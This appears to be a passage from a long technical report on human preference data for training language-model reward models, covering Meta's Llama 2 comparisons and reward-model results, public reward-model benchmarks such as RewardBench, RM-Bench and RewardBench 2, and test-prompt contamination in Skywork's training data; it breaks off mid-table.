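Outsiders can learn much less about the labels behind current models than about those behind models from 2022 and 2023. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen for answers to ten questions. These included who the annotators were, where the prompts came from and how many comparisons the company had. Only the documents for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama gave detailed answers. The documents for GPT-5 and Claude 4 did not make clear whether the companies used human labels in training or, if they did, how.

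Meta also disclosed less over time. For Llama 3 in 2024, it explained that annotators could edit the better of two answers, so some prompts had three ranked answers (edited, chosen and rejected). It also acknowledged that models had generated most of its training data. For Llama 4 in 2025, it said little more than that it combined human data from vendors with synthetic data to reduce safety risks.

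Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline besides secrecy. Developers now write mostly about reasoning and tool use, and they may have little new to report about human feedback. They also rely more on two substitutes for it, AI feedback and automatic checking. In automatic checking, a program verifies that a mathematical answer is right or that code passes its tests, so nobody has to state a preference.

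Newer documents show that Anthropic still uses human preference labels. The *Claude Opus 5 system card* states that the company hires workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Anthropic uses these ratings alongside the AI-generated labels of Constitutional AI.

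Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists "human-preference data" among its post-training data, alongside instruction-tuning data and reinforcement-learning data. Google (2026) used the same sentence in the training summary that European Union law requires for Gemini, and in the summary for Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download. The sentence gives no amounts, so it could describe a few thousand comparisons or many millions.

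It is less clear whether OpenAI still buys preference comparisons. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, and that experienced professionals helped create examples of office work. OpenAI also used synthetic data from its earlier models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* mentions data from users and from "human trainers and researchers". Neither document mentions preference labels. But the European form used for the *Public Summary* has no heading for them, so a company could leave them out or put them under "other sources of data". The omission is therefore almost no evidence either way.

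New laws have produced more documents but little more detail on this point. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's Californian disclosure as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 required categories. In Europe, many developers had published nothing, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Lambert thinks nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models.

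Because of this silence, the fullest published comparison of in-house and public preference data dates from July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. The models are long obsolete, but Meta published the size of every weekly batch of annotations, the training recipe, and the accuracy of its reward models on both kinds of data.

### How Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons

A Meta annotator wrote a prompt and read two answers. To make the answers differ, Meta sampled them from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is. The annotator had to choose one, with no separate option for a tie, and rate it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

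Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, under separate guidelines. For safety, annotators wrote prompts intended to provoke bad behaviour and also recorded which answers were safe. In 18% of the safety pairs, the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe; in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would also find the safer answer better. The dataset therefore partly reflects Meta's policy instead of its annotators' choices, though the rule may be sensible for a chatbot.

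Touvron and colleagues describe four tests for prospective annotators. In one, candidates graded and ranked answers, and passed only if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Chalkidis cautions that these tests may have applied only to the people who wrote example answers. If they also applied to the people who compared answers, Meta selected those people for agreement, much as OpenAI had for its summaries, which would have made the labels easier for a reward model to predict.

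Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Of the total, 20% came in the first seven weeks and 45% in the last three. Meta was adding annotators, and its existing annotators were getting faster. Meta also moved annotators from simple prompts to harder ones, and the average conversation, including its answer, grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or parts of words).

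The policy was improving at the same time, which made the annotators' job harder. With two good answers to compare, they chose "negligibly better / unsure" far more often in later batches and "significantly better" less often. The newest on-policy comparisons match the policy best, but many of them are close calls with noisy labels, a drawback that the number of pairs doesn't show.

Meta added to these about 1.5 million public comparisons from the collections described earlier: both halves of HH-RLHF, OpenAI's summary and WebGPT comparisons, Stack Exchange, part of SHP, and a synthetic set. Stack Exchange made up 69% of the public pool, so Meta's test largely compares paid annotators' judgments of Llama's answers with programmers' votes on each other's answers. HH-RLHF is a closer match for Meta's data because it also has conversations with a chatbot and choices by paid workers, but its answers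 averaged 88 tokens in the helpfulness half and 46 in the harmlessness half, against 234 in Meta's data.

Meta had already set aside millions of example answers from third-party datasets in favour of 27,540 from its own vendors, and it reports that its results notably improved. It also found that annotations from different vendors led to markedly different models, so paying for data did not guarantee its quality. For preference pairs, however, Meta kept the public data and mixed it with its own.

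### Margins and mixtures

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The most helpful answer to a dangerous request can also be the least safe, which makes it hard for a single model to learn both goals. Each reward model started from a version of the chat model, because a reward model with less knowledge can't detect when the chat model's answers are made up and may reward them if they sound confident.

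Meta then changed the Bradley-Terry loss to make use of the four ratings. It subtracted a margin m from the gap between the two scores, s(chosen) and s(rejected):

loss = −ln σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected) − m)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the same function that turns a gap between scores into a predicted preference. The margin is larger the more strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer. Meta tried small margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings, and large margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

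In the earlier pair, the chosen answer scored 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, so the loss without a margin is 0.37. If the annotator rated the chosen answer "significantly better", the large margin of 3 is subtracted from the gap of 0.8, leaving −2.2, and the loss rises to 2.31. The slope of the loss, which sets the strength of the correction, rises from 0.31 to 0.90. The reward model has ranked the pair correctly, but the correction is almost as strong as for a serious mistake, and it pushes the two scores further apart. The loss returns to 0.37 only when the gap between the scores reaches 3.8.

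The table shows the loss for this pair under each rating, and what the large margin did to accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test.

| Annotator's rating | Large margin | Loss at a gap of 0.8 | Accuracy without margin | Accuracy with large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 2.31 | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2 | 1.46 | 66.9% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.80 | 59.8% | 60.5% |
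| Negligibly better / unsure | 0 | 0.37 | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 62.9% |

The gain is only about half a point, and the small margin did about as well, with 63.0% overall. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each weekly batch for testing, so the helpfulness test has at most 14,000 pairs, and each overall figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points or more. Comparing two models on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty about the difference, but half a point is still weak evidence of an improvement. Margins also stretch the scores, so a gap of 0.8 no longer corresponds to a predicted preference of 69%. Meta found that scores moved towards the two extremes, and warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

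The safety labels were more useful. Meta added a second term to the safety model's loss to train it to recognise unsafe answers directly. The share of unsafe answers it caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. A buyer can request such labels in its annotation guidelines, whereas public datasets include them only if their makers happened to collect them.

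Meta trained its helpfulness reward model on all its own helpfulness comparisons plus an equal amount of data drawn at random from its safety comparisons and the public datasets. It trained its safety reward model on all its own safety comparisons and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, with helpfulness data, both its own and public, making up 10% of the mixture. That 10% especially helped with pairs in which both answers were safe. Because Meta used only a sample of the public data for the helpfulness model, the figure of 1.5 million is the size of the pool, not the amount used in training. Both models trained for a single pass over their data because longer training had led to overfitting in earlier experiments.

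### Accuracy on six test sets

Meta compared its reward models with GPT-4 and two public reward models, SteamSHP-XL and one from the Open Assistant project. The makers of SHP trained SteamSHP-XL on their Reddit data. Meta tested GPT-4, which is not a reward model, by showing it two answers and asking it to choose the better one. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of each model.

| Test set | SteamSHP-XL | Open Assistant | GPT-4 | Meta, safety | Meta, helpfulness |
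|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Helpfulness | 52.8% | 53.8% | 58.6% | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Meta Safety | 43.8% | 53.4% | 58.1% | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.8% | 67.7% | not tested | 55.4% | 72.0% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 34.2% | 68.4% | not tested | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI summaries | 54.7% | 71.7% | not tested | 71.7% | 75.5% |
| SHP | 75.7% | 55.0% | not tested | 65.2% | 80.0% |

On Meta's helpfulness test, the public reward models did only slightly better than chance, and Meta's own helpfulness model beat Open Assistant's by 9.4 points. Meta's model also had the best score on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs, OpenAI's summaries and SHP. The public model SteamSHP-XL scored 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs, far below chance, which means it usually preferred the answer that people had marked as more harmful. This is probably because it had learned to favour informative answers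 but never learned when to refuse.

The 63.2% accuracy of Meta's helpfulness model is an average over clear and close pairs. The model was right on 80.7% of the pairs that annotators had rated "significantly better", 67.5% of those rated "better", 60.9% of those rated "slightly better" and 54.7% of the near ties. The safety model's accuracy on the safety test fell even more steeply, from 94.3% on the clearest pairs to 55.3% on the near ties. Touvron and colleagues argue that the clear pairs matter most for improving the policy. They add that annotators agree more often on those pairs, but they don't give the rates, so we can't tell how close 63.2% comes to the highest accuracy possible.

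Overall accuracy depends heavily on how many close calls a test contains. If the four ratings, from clearest to closest, made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the pairs, Meta's helpfulness model would score about 70%. With those proportions reversed, it would score about 62%. Equal shares would give 66%, so Meta's real test, on which the model scored 63.2%, must contain a larger share of close calls. Part of the nine-point gap between that score and the model's 72.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs may therefore come from the mix of pairs. The gap doesn't show that the model predicted Anthropic's crowdworkers better than Meta's own annotators.

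Meta also trained reward models of several sizes on the weekly batches as they accumulated. Accuracy rose with more data and with larger models, and it had not levelled off by the end. Touvron and colleagues conclude that still more annotation would have helped. That is plausible, but the later batches were also newer, longer and closer to the current policy, so the gains may have come from those differences rather than from the amount of data. To separate the two explanations, Meta would have had to collect more comparisons of the old model's answers, which companies have little reason to pay for.

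### Why the comparison doesn't isolate in-house labels

Meta's helpfulness test measures how well a reward model predicts which answers Meta's annotators prefer. The annotators wrote the prompts and compared answers from Meta's models, following Meta's guidelines. Meta's reward model had trained on a very large number of such comparisons, and the public models on none. Touvron and colleagues say they expected their models to do best on their own tests. We would expect a model trained only on Anthropic's comparisons to have a similar advantage on Anthropic's test.

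We can't judge the reverse case from the table, because Meta's model trained on data from every source in it, including the public ones. Its 72.0% on Anthropic Helpful and 80.0% on SHP show that one large model can learn several groups' preferences at once, but not that labels from Meta's annotators help predict other people's choices.

The reward models also differed greatly in size. SteamSHP-XL started from a language model with about 3 billion parameters, Open Assistant's from one with less than half a billion, and Meta's from Llama 2 chat models with 7 to 70 billion. Meta's own experiments show that larger reward models are more accurate. In the SHP row, Meta's helpfulness model led SteamSHP-XL by 4.3 points, although both had trained on SHP. Its larger size is the most likely reason, because the labels in SHP are Reddit votes, which in-house annotation shouldn't help much to predict.

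GPT-4's result suggests the same thing. Prompted with only a one-line question, it scored 58.6% on Meta's helpfulness test, about halfway between Open Assistant's 53.8% and Meta's 63.2%. A more capable model apparently closed half the gap without training on Meta's labels, though this is only a rough guide because GPT-4 and Open Assistant's model differ in much more than capability. The other half is a fairer estimate of what Meta's data and training method added, but it may be too high, because GPT-4 would probably have done better if Meta had given it the annotators' guidelines.

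The comparison between Meta's two reward models may be the most informative in the table. Both started from the same family of chat models and used large amounts of in-house data. They differed mainly in their mixture of safety and helpfulness comparisons. On Anthropic Helpful, the safety model scored 55.4% and the helpfulness model 72.0%. The safety model did worse than either of the small public models, despite Meta's more than a million in-house comparisons. Changing what annotators judged made a difference of 16.6 points, more than the 9.4 points that separated Meta's helpfulness model from Open Assistant's on Meta's own test. The two mixtures also contained different public data, so this comparison isn't perfectly clean either. Still, it is strong evidence that in-house labels predict preferences well only when the annotation guidelines match what the test measures.

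### From reward models to Llama 2-Chat

Meta used the two reward models to train five successive versions of its chat model. For the first four, it picked answers by best-of-N and trained the model to imitate them. For the fifth, it added PPO. The reward during PPO was the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as risky or if the safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it.

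The resulting chatbot's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's own reward models scored it higher on both helpfulness and safety from the third version onwards. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained to earn high scores from a reward model will naturally do well when that model is the judge, so they also used GPT-4. The final version's lead was smaller under GPT-4, though its win rate was still above 60% excluding ties. Human raters put the largest model almost level with ChatGPT, with 36% wins, 31.5% ties and therefore 32.5% losses, which is a win rate of about 53% excluding ties.

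The human raters and GPT-4 judged different sets of prompts, and the raters' set had none on coding or reasoning, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The raters also disagreed a good deal. Their scores on Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance as kappa does, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lowest when the two chatbots were about equally good, as in the comparison with ChatGPT. These results show that Meta's data, models and training method together produced a competitive chatbot for 2023, but not what the in-house labels contributed, because Meta reports no version of Llama 2-Chat trained with public preference data alone.

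### Did the public data do any harm?

Touvron and colleagues report no negative transfer from the public datasets, meaning that adding public comparisons did not make their reward models worse. They therefore kept the public data, hoping it would help the reward models generalise and make them harder for the policy to exploit.

This is useful to know, but Meta doesn't give the accuracy of the same reward model with and without the public data, so a loss of half a point could have gone unnoticed or seemed too small to mention. Meta found no harm, but the benefits it hoped for remained a conjecture. Its recipe also limited the risk, because public comparisons were at most half of the helpfulness mixture and Meta chose that recipe only after trying others. A team with 5,000 comparisons of its own and a million Stack Exchange votes can't assume that the same will hold for its mixture.

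Meta used public data to build its first reward models while its own annotation was getting under way. After the first week, there were about 270 times as many public comparisons as in-house ones, and after 14 weeks there were still slightly more. The public data was probably most useful in the early weeks, when Meta would otherwise have had only a few thousand comparisons to train on. Meta doesn't report how accurate those first models were.

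Meta also had a reward model trained only on public datasets. It used this model during policy training to check whether the policy was scoring higher on the in-house reward models without really improving. In that case, the in-house scores would have kept rising while the public model's scores stalled or fell, but Touvron and colleagues saw no such divergence. So a reward model trained on other people's labels of other models' answers broadly scored each version of Llama 2-Chat higher than the last. This is some evidence that public data transfers to an in-house policy, although detecting an average improvement in a policy is much easier than choosing between two of its answers. Meta's table omits the public-only model's accuracy on its test, which would have been the most direct comparison of the two kinds of data, especially if the model was the same size as the in-house ones.

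## How reward models are benchmarked

Until 2024, developers usually tested a reward model on held-out pairs from its training datasets, as Meta did. Zhilin Wang (2025), who led NVIDIA's work on the HelpSteer datasets, argues in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* that the best way to do well on those tests was to overfit the matching training set. Public benchmarks usually take their questions from other sources, and anyone can run a reward model on them.

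Some benchmarks test whether a reward model predicts human preferences, and others test whether it recognises a correct answer. A method can do well on the first and badly on the second. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on a trivial rule that always prefers the longer answer. The rule matched people's votes 59.8% of the time, but when one answer was correct and the other wrong, it picked the correct one only 46% of the time, and only 31% on coding problems.

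The highest accuracy a reward model can reach also depends on the kind of test. Disagreement between people limits accuracy on human votes, but a model can score 100% on a test of correctness if the labels contain no mistakes. Several well-known benchmarks fit neither description because a language model labeled which answer was better.

| Benchmark | Size | What decides the right answer |
|---|---|---|
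| RewardBench | 2,985 pairs | Varies: known bugs, reference solutions, GPT-4 ratings, human checks |
| RM-Bench | About 1,330 prompts, each answer in three styles | Correctness, often through a planted error |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs from GPT-4o, 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Known solutions to exam and coding questions |
| RMB | 49 scenarios | GPT-4's judgement |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human part | 16,038 pairs | One visitor's vote on Chatbot Arena |
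| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness part | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | Known solutions and automatic checks |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, mostly with four answers | Varies by domain |

### RewardBench and its faults

Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench mostly from existing test sets and divided it into four sections. The 358 Chat pairs contrast answers of very different quality, such as one from GPT-4 Turbo and one from a much weaker model. The 456 Chat Hard pairs include polished answers that respond to a slightly different question from the one asked. In the 740 Safety pairs, the reward model should prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous, but not when a harmless request merely contains an alarming word. The 1,431 Reasoning pairs consist of 447 on mathematics and 984 on code. The code pairs cover the same 164 programming problems in six languages, and each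 pair has a working solution and a buggy one.

The benchmark originally had a fifth section, made up of older test sets such as Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and Reddit votes. It had half the weight of each of the others, or about 11% of the total score. The other four sections count equally, as do mathematics and code within Reasoning.

RewardBench's public leaderboard eventually covered more than 100 models. According to Wang, the top score rose from 86% in March 2024 to over 95% that December. People then began to examine the benchmark's response pairs more closely.

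In each mathematics pair, a person wrote the correct solution and a language model wrote the wrong one, and the final answer is formatted differently in each. A reward model could tell them apart by the formatting without checking any mathematics. Because of the weighting, these 447 pairs determine an eighth of the four-section score.

Some of the Chat Hard labels came from GPT-4. Wang reports that reward models trained on GPT-4's labels performed differently on this section's GPT-4-labelled pairs than on its human-labelled ones. GPT-4's preferences apparently have a recognisable style, which a model can learn from a dataset such as UltraFeedback and use on the test.

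Wang guesses that only about 95% of RewardBench's labels are correct. If so, a flawless judge would score about 95%, and a model that scores 97.8% must agree with more than half of the wrong labels. Wang's figure is an estimate rather than a count, but small differences between top scores are hard to interpret even if it is wrong.

### Removing clues from style

RM-Bench, from late 2024, is designed so that a reward model can't use style to identify the right answer. In its chat section, the same model generates both answers, and the wrong one is a copy of the right one with a deliberate error, sometimes a single changed word. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version, and a detailed version with headings and bullet points.

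RM-Bench pairs every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, giving nine comparisons. In the three "easy" ones, the right answer has the more elaborate style; in the three "normal" ones, the styles match; and in the three "hard" ones, the wrong answer is more elaborate. A model that judged only by style would score 100%, 50% and 0% respectively, averaging 50%, the same as guessing. According to Wang, the best model in the original tests scored 70% overall and 55% on the hard comparisons. In June 2025 he recommended RM-Bench as the best general choice.

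JudgeBench controls for style by taking both answers from one strong model. It draws on exam, reasoning and coding questions with known solutions, and keeps only those the model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. In early results, the best conventional reward model scored 64%. Reasoning models did better when they worked out their own solution before choosing. The usual test set has only 350 pairs, so the standard error at a score of 80% is about two points, and a lead of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

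Wang also questions how useful JudgeBench is, because a developer can automatically check the policy's answers to problems with known solutions during training, without a reward model. This objection is fair for training but weaker for best-of-N, where a user's question has no known solution and something still has to choose among the answers.

### GPT-4's judgement and people's votes

RMB covers 37 scenarios about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026). In some items the reward model compares two responses, and in others it picks the best from a longer list. GPT-4 supplied the labels. In the original results, GPT-4o ranked first, and the best conventional reward model was Starling-RM-34B, which was trained on Nectar, a dataset also labeled by GPT-4.

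Scores on other benchmarks strengthen the suspicion that this was no coincidence. In *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), Starling beats the smaller InternLM2-7B-Reward on RMB, 72.0% to 67.1%, but loses to it on RewardBench 2, 45.5% to 53.4%. The Fudan NLP Lab, which built RMB, reports that the benchmark's scores track the results of policy training, but Zhilin Wang points out that GPT-4 also judged some of those results.

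Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) without language-model judges or expert annotators. Its human part uses 16,038 votes from 6,120 Chatbot Arena visitors, who compared answers from 20 leading chatbots in more than 121 languages. The accuracy score excludes ties. The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, matched 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of language-model judges matched 68.6%. Each pair has only one vote, so we can't tell how much higher a model could score.

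For the correctness part, the researchers took problems from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following. One of four smaller language models answered each problem 32 times, and the researchers discarded most problems on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. The remaining mistakes are ones a language model makes naturally, as it would during training, whereas planted errors may look different. With 32 answers per problem, the researchers could also measure best-of-N directly, and they found that many reward models made worse choices on coding problems as the number of answers increased.

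Athene-RM-70B was also the best reward model on correctness. Four of PPE's nine authors had helped make Athene, and Wang notes that outsiders can't tell whether its training data resembled the test. This is a milder version of the problem with Meta's comparison, in which the company that wrote the test also had the winning model.

### One right answer among four

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced most of the pairs with sets of four answers, only one of them right. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer above any given wrong answer 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the right answer with probability

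0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73% of the time. A model with 95% accuracy on pairs would get 86%. The five-point gap between these two models on pairs becomes a gap of 13 points, which leaves more room to tell good reward models apart. Random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

The comparisons aren't independent, because all three involve the score of the same right answer. If they were, a model that guessed at random would succeed only 12.5% of the time (0.5³), not 25%. If we assume, more realistically, that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same spread, a model with 90% accuracy on pairs would pick the right answer out of four about 78% of the time.

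Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The change of format alone would lower the score of a model with 90% accuracy on pairs by 12 to 17 points.

About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that had never been published, and the researchers checked all of them for overlap with 20 common tests of language models. The six domains differ in how they establish the right answer:

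| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers established the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checks rules such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote of models' answers, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written criteria; people checked half |
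| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Manual; several answers are equally right |

A typical question in the Ties domain is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Wang doubts that a model trained on pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss should be expected to meet the second condition. But the condition has a practical purpose, because a policy trained on a reward model that scored "red" far above the other right answers would learn to answer "red" every time.

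Wang's objections to the other domains are more serious. He found a Factuality item in which the answer labeled correct broke a requirement of the prompt that the answers labeled wrong met. He also says language models alone decided the labels for Factuality, Focus and Safety, though people checked half the Safety items. Still, these three domains contain 76% of the prompts, and their labels depend heavily on language models.

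The domains count equally in the final score despite their different sizes, so each prompt in precise instruction following has about three times the weight of one in Focus. Models also do worst in that domain. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the best conventional reward model in June 2025, averaged 76.7% overall but only 37.2% on precise instructions. Without that domain, its average would have been 84.6%. Someone choosing a reward model for ordinary conversation could reasonably ignore precise instruction following and look at the other domain scores separately.

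### When benchmarks disagree

A reward model can lead on one benchmark and do badly on another. The table compares four public models that all scored above 80% on the original RewardBench. The RewardBench 2 scores of Eurus and Starling come from Wang, He and colleagues.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | First place in October 2024 | 75.8% | 56.6% |
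| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 89.0% | 66.5% | 60.6% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.6% | 58.1% | 62.0% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 81.4% | 45.5% | 62.9% |

The four models rank in the same order on RewardBench 2 as on RewardBench, but in exactly the reverse order on human votes. Skywork's model, the leader on RewardBench, predicted votes less accurately than the rule that always prefers the longer answer. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but other results are similar. Frick and colleagues found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in policy training. In a later comparison by the Skywork team, cited by Wang, scores on PPE's human votes and on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of just 0.03. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) also produced rankings that differ from those of earlier benchmarks.

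Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank the 20 chatbots, and compared the ranking with the one produced by people's votes. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs of all the systems tested, but it ranked the chatbots more accurately than any other reward model. Its errors on single pairs must have largely cancelled out over thousands of comparisons. This may be because it had learned to ignore length, which sways many individual votes but is a weaker sign of which chatbot is better.

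### How test prompts got into Skywork's training data

The Chinese company Skywork AI trained two reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs, all from public sources. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2024) reports that the models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench in October 2024. Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's lead author, then found that the training data contained some of the benchmark's prompts.

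*MagPie RewardBench Contamination* lists the RewardBench prompts that share a run of at least seven words with a prompt in the Skywork data. The counts add up to 673, more than a fifth of the benchmark. They include 233 of the 447 mathematics prompts and 297 of the code prompts, though the code matches probably cover only about 50 problems, each repeated in six programming languages. Some of the matches may be only stock phrases.

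The overlap in prompts seems to have been accidental. Most of Skywork's pairs came from the Magpie datasets, whose makers gave a language model the opening of a chat with no message in it and let it invent the user's request. Lambert traced the overlap to a set made this way with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. He thinks Meta had probably trained Llama on some of the prompts and Llama then reproduced them.

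The overlap he measured was only in the prompts. In Skywork's data, Llama generated the answers to these prompts, and ArmoRM, an older reward model, chose between those answers. Skywork's models were therefore trained on some of the test prompts, but there is no sign that they were trained on the test's own labelled answers.

Lambert published the overlapping prompts and a cleaned copy of the dataset, and flagged the affected models on the leaderboard. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork released a second version of its data without 4,957 overlapping pairs. That is about 6% of the original.

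The correction made little difference to the rankings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives the RewardBench leaderboard as of September 2025, where Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data ranked fourth and the original ranked sixth. On RewardBench 2, whose prompts are mostly new, the original scored 75.8% and the cleaned version 75.3%. The overlap doesn't seem to be the reason Skywork's models did well.

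### The leading scores in 2026

Top scores have risen a great deal since mid-2025. The table shows the leading scores from before July 2025 and those that the tracking site Wizwand listed in June 2026.

| Benchmark | Earlier leading score | Leading score in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1% | 97.8% |
| RM-Bench | 86% | 96% |
| RMB | 74% | 89.3% |
| JudgeBench | 80.9% | 93.3% |
| PPE, human votes | 68.6% | 79.8% |
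| RewardBench 2 | 77.2% | 92.1% |

Wizwand's list is incomplete, so the true records may be higher than those in the table. For example, it gives a top score of 90.3% for the Focus domain of RewardBench 2, although Malik and colleagues had reported 97.6% a year earlier. Wang, He and colleagues still used all of these benchmarks except the original RewardBench to test their own model in September 2026. In August 2026, the Stanford AIMS Lab still classed RewardBench 2 as not saturated, with results for 188 models.

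Skywork-Reward-V2, released in July 2025, held the record on RewardBench, RM-Bench, RMB and PPE's human votes with only 8 billion parameters. The company has not released the model's 40 million training preference pairs, although the 80,000 pairs used to train the first Skywork models were public.

In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Wang looked for indirect signs that the new model had learned the tests themselves. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an odd instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, so K becomes KKKKK. The repetition does not affect whether an answer is right. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters in the answers, then rescored five Skywork models.

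Accuracy fell for all of them. Four models, including one trained on 26 million of the same pairs, lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The record-holding model lost 13.6 points, falling from 80.5% to 66.9%, which put it below the model trained on 26 million pairs. It got 21 fewer questions right, while the model with less data got 7 fewer. The test is small, and Wang says it doesn't prove contamination. But the extra 14 million pairs helped only when the odd instruction was present, which is hard to explain if they had simply made the model better at judging knowledge questions.

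Wang's employer publishes competing reward models, but anyone can repeat the test. Searching the training data, as Lambert did, would be much more conclusive. Skywork's first overlap was discovered because the company had published its data. Wang worries that developers who hide their data can tune it to the benchmarks with little risk, while those who publish it fall behind on the leaderboards and may give up.

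### Do public benchmarks favour public data?

Public benchmarks probably favour some public datasets, mainly because people assemble those datasets with the benchmarks in mind. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two public collections, Skywork's and a mixture called Tulu, which GPT-4o had labelled. The model trained on Skywork data scored 93.7% on Focus and 88.0% on Safety, against 71.3% and 81.1% for the one trained on Tulu. On Factuality, the Tulu model did better, scoring 74.3% against 62.9%. Focus and Safety are based on sections of the original RewardBench, which was Skywork's main test, whereas Factuality is new.

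Training data can match a benchmark without any cheating. Skywork included public data about refusals and about answers that look good but contain errors. Both are useful for a reward model to learn, and RewardBench measured both. Once a mixture does well on a leaderboard, other developers adopt it. Of the ten open models whose September 2025 ranks appear in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, seven came from Skywork or from research groups that Liu and colleagues list as users of its data.

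The source of the test answers can also bias a benchmark, though to a smaller degree. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on. A benchmark whose answers came mostly from Llama could distort the benchmark results of reward models built on Llama, which is why RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models.

It is unknown whether this puts in-house data at a disadvantage, because the large companies don't submit their internal reward models to public leaderboards. Their chatbots do appear there, prompted to act as judges. In the first RewardBench 2 results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5%, about level with QRM-Gemma-2-27B at 76.7%. But a chatbot asked to pick an answer is a poor substitute for the reward model its maker uses in training. Results for such judges can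 also be erratic. On Math, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.1%, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.4%.

A private test set can measure things that public benchmarks can't. A company can fill it with its own customers' requests and its newest model's answers, have its own annotators label them under its current guidelines, and replace the questions every month. Outsiders can't train on it, even by accident. Scores on private and public test sets can differ widely. For example, public reward models did little better than chance on Meta's helpfulness pairs.

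A private test, like Meta's, tends to favour its owner's reward model, which makes the results hard for others to trust. Lambert noted when he announced RewardBench in Interconnects' *Evaluations* that hidden test sets also become expensive, because their owner has to run and maintain every evaluation. Wang would still like some public leaderboards to use hidden questions. Frick and colleagues suggest replacing old Arena votes with new ones, which would also keep the test answers up to date.

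## Experiments that vary the training data

Researchers can isolate the effect of the training data by training several reward models from the same starting model on different preference pairs. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA did this when they released HelpSteer3-Preference. They started each conventional reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, used the same variant of the Bradley-Terry loss, trained for at most one pass over the data, and tested the models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

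| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Preference | Over 75,000 | 73.6% | 64.9% |
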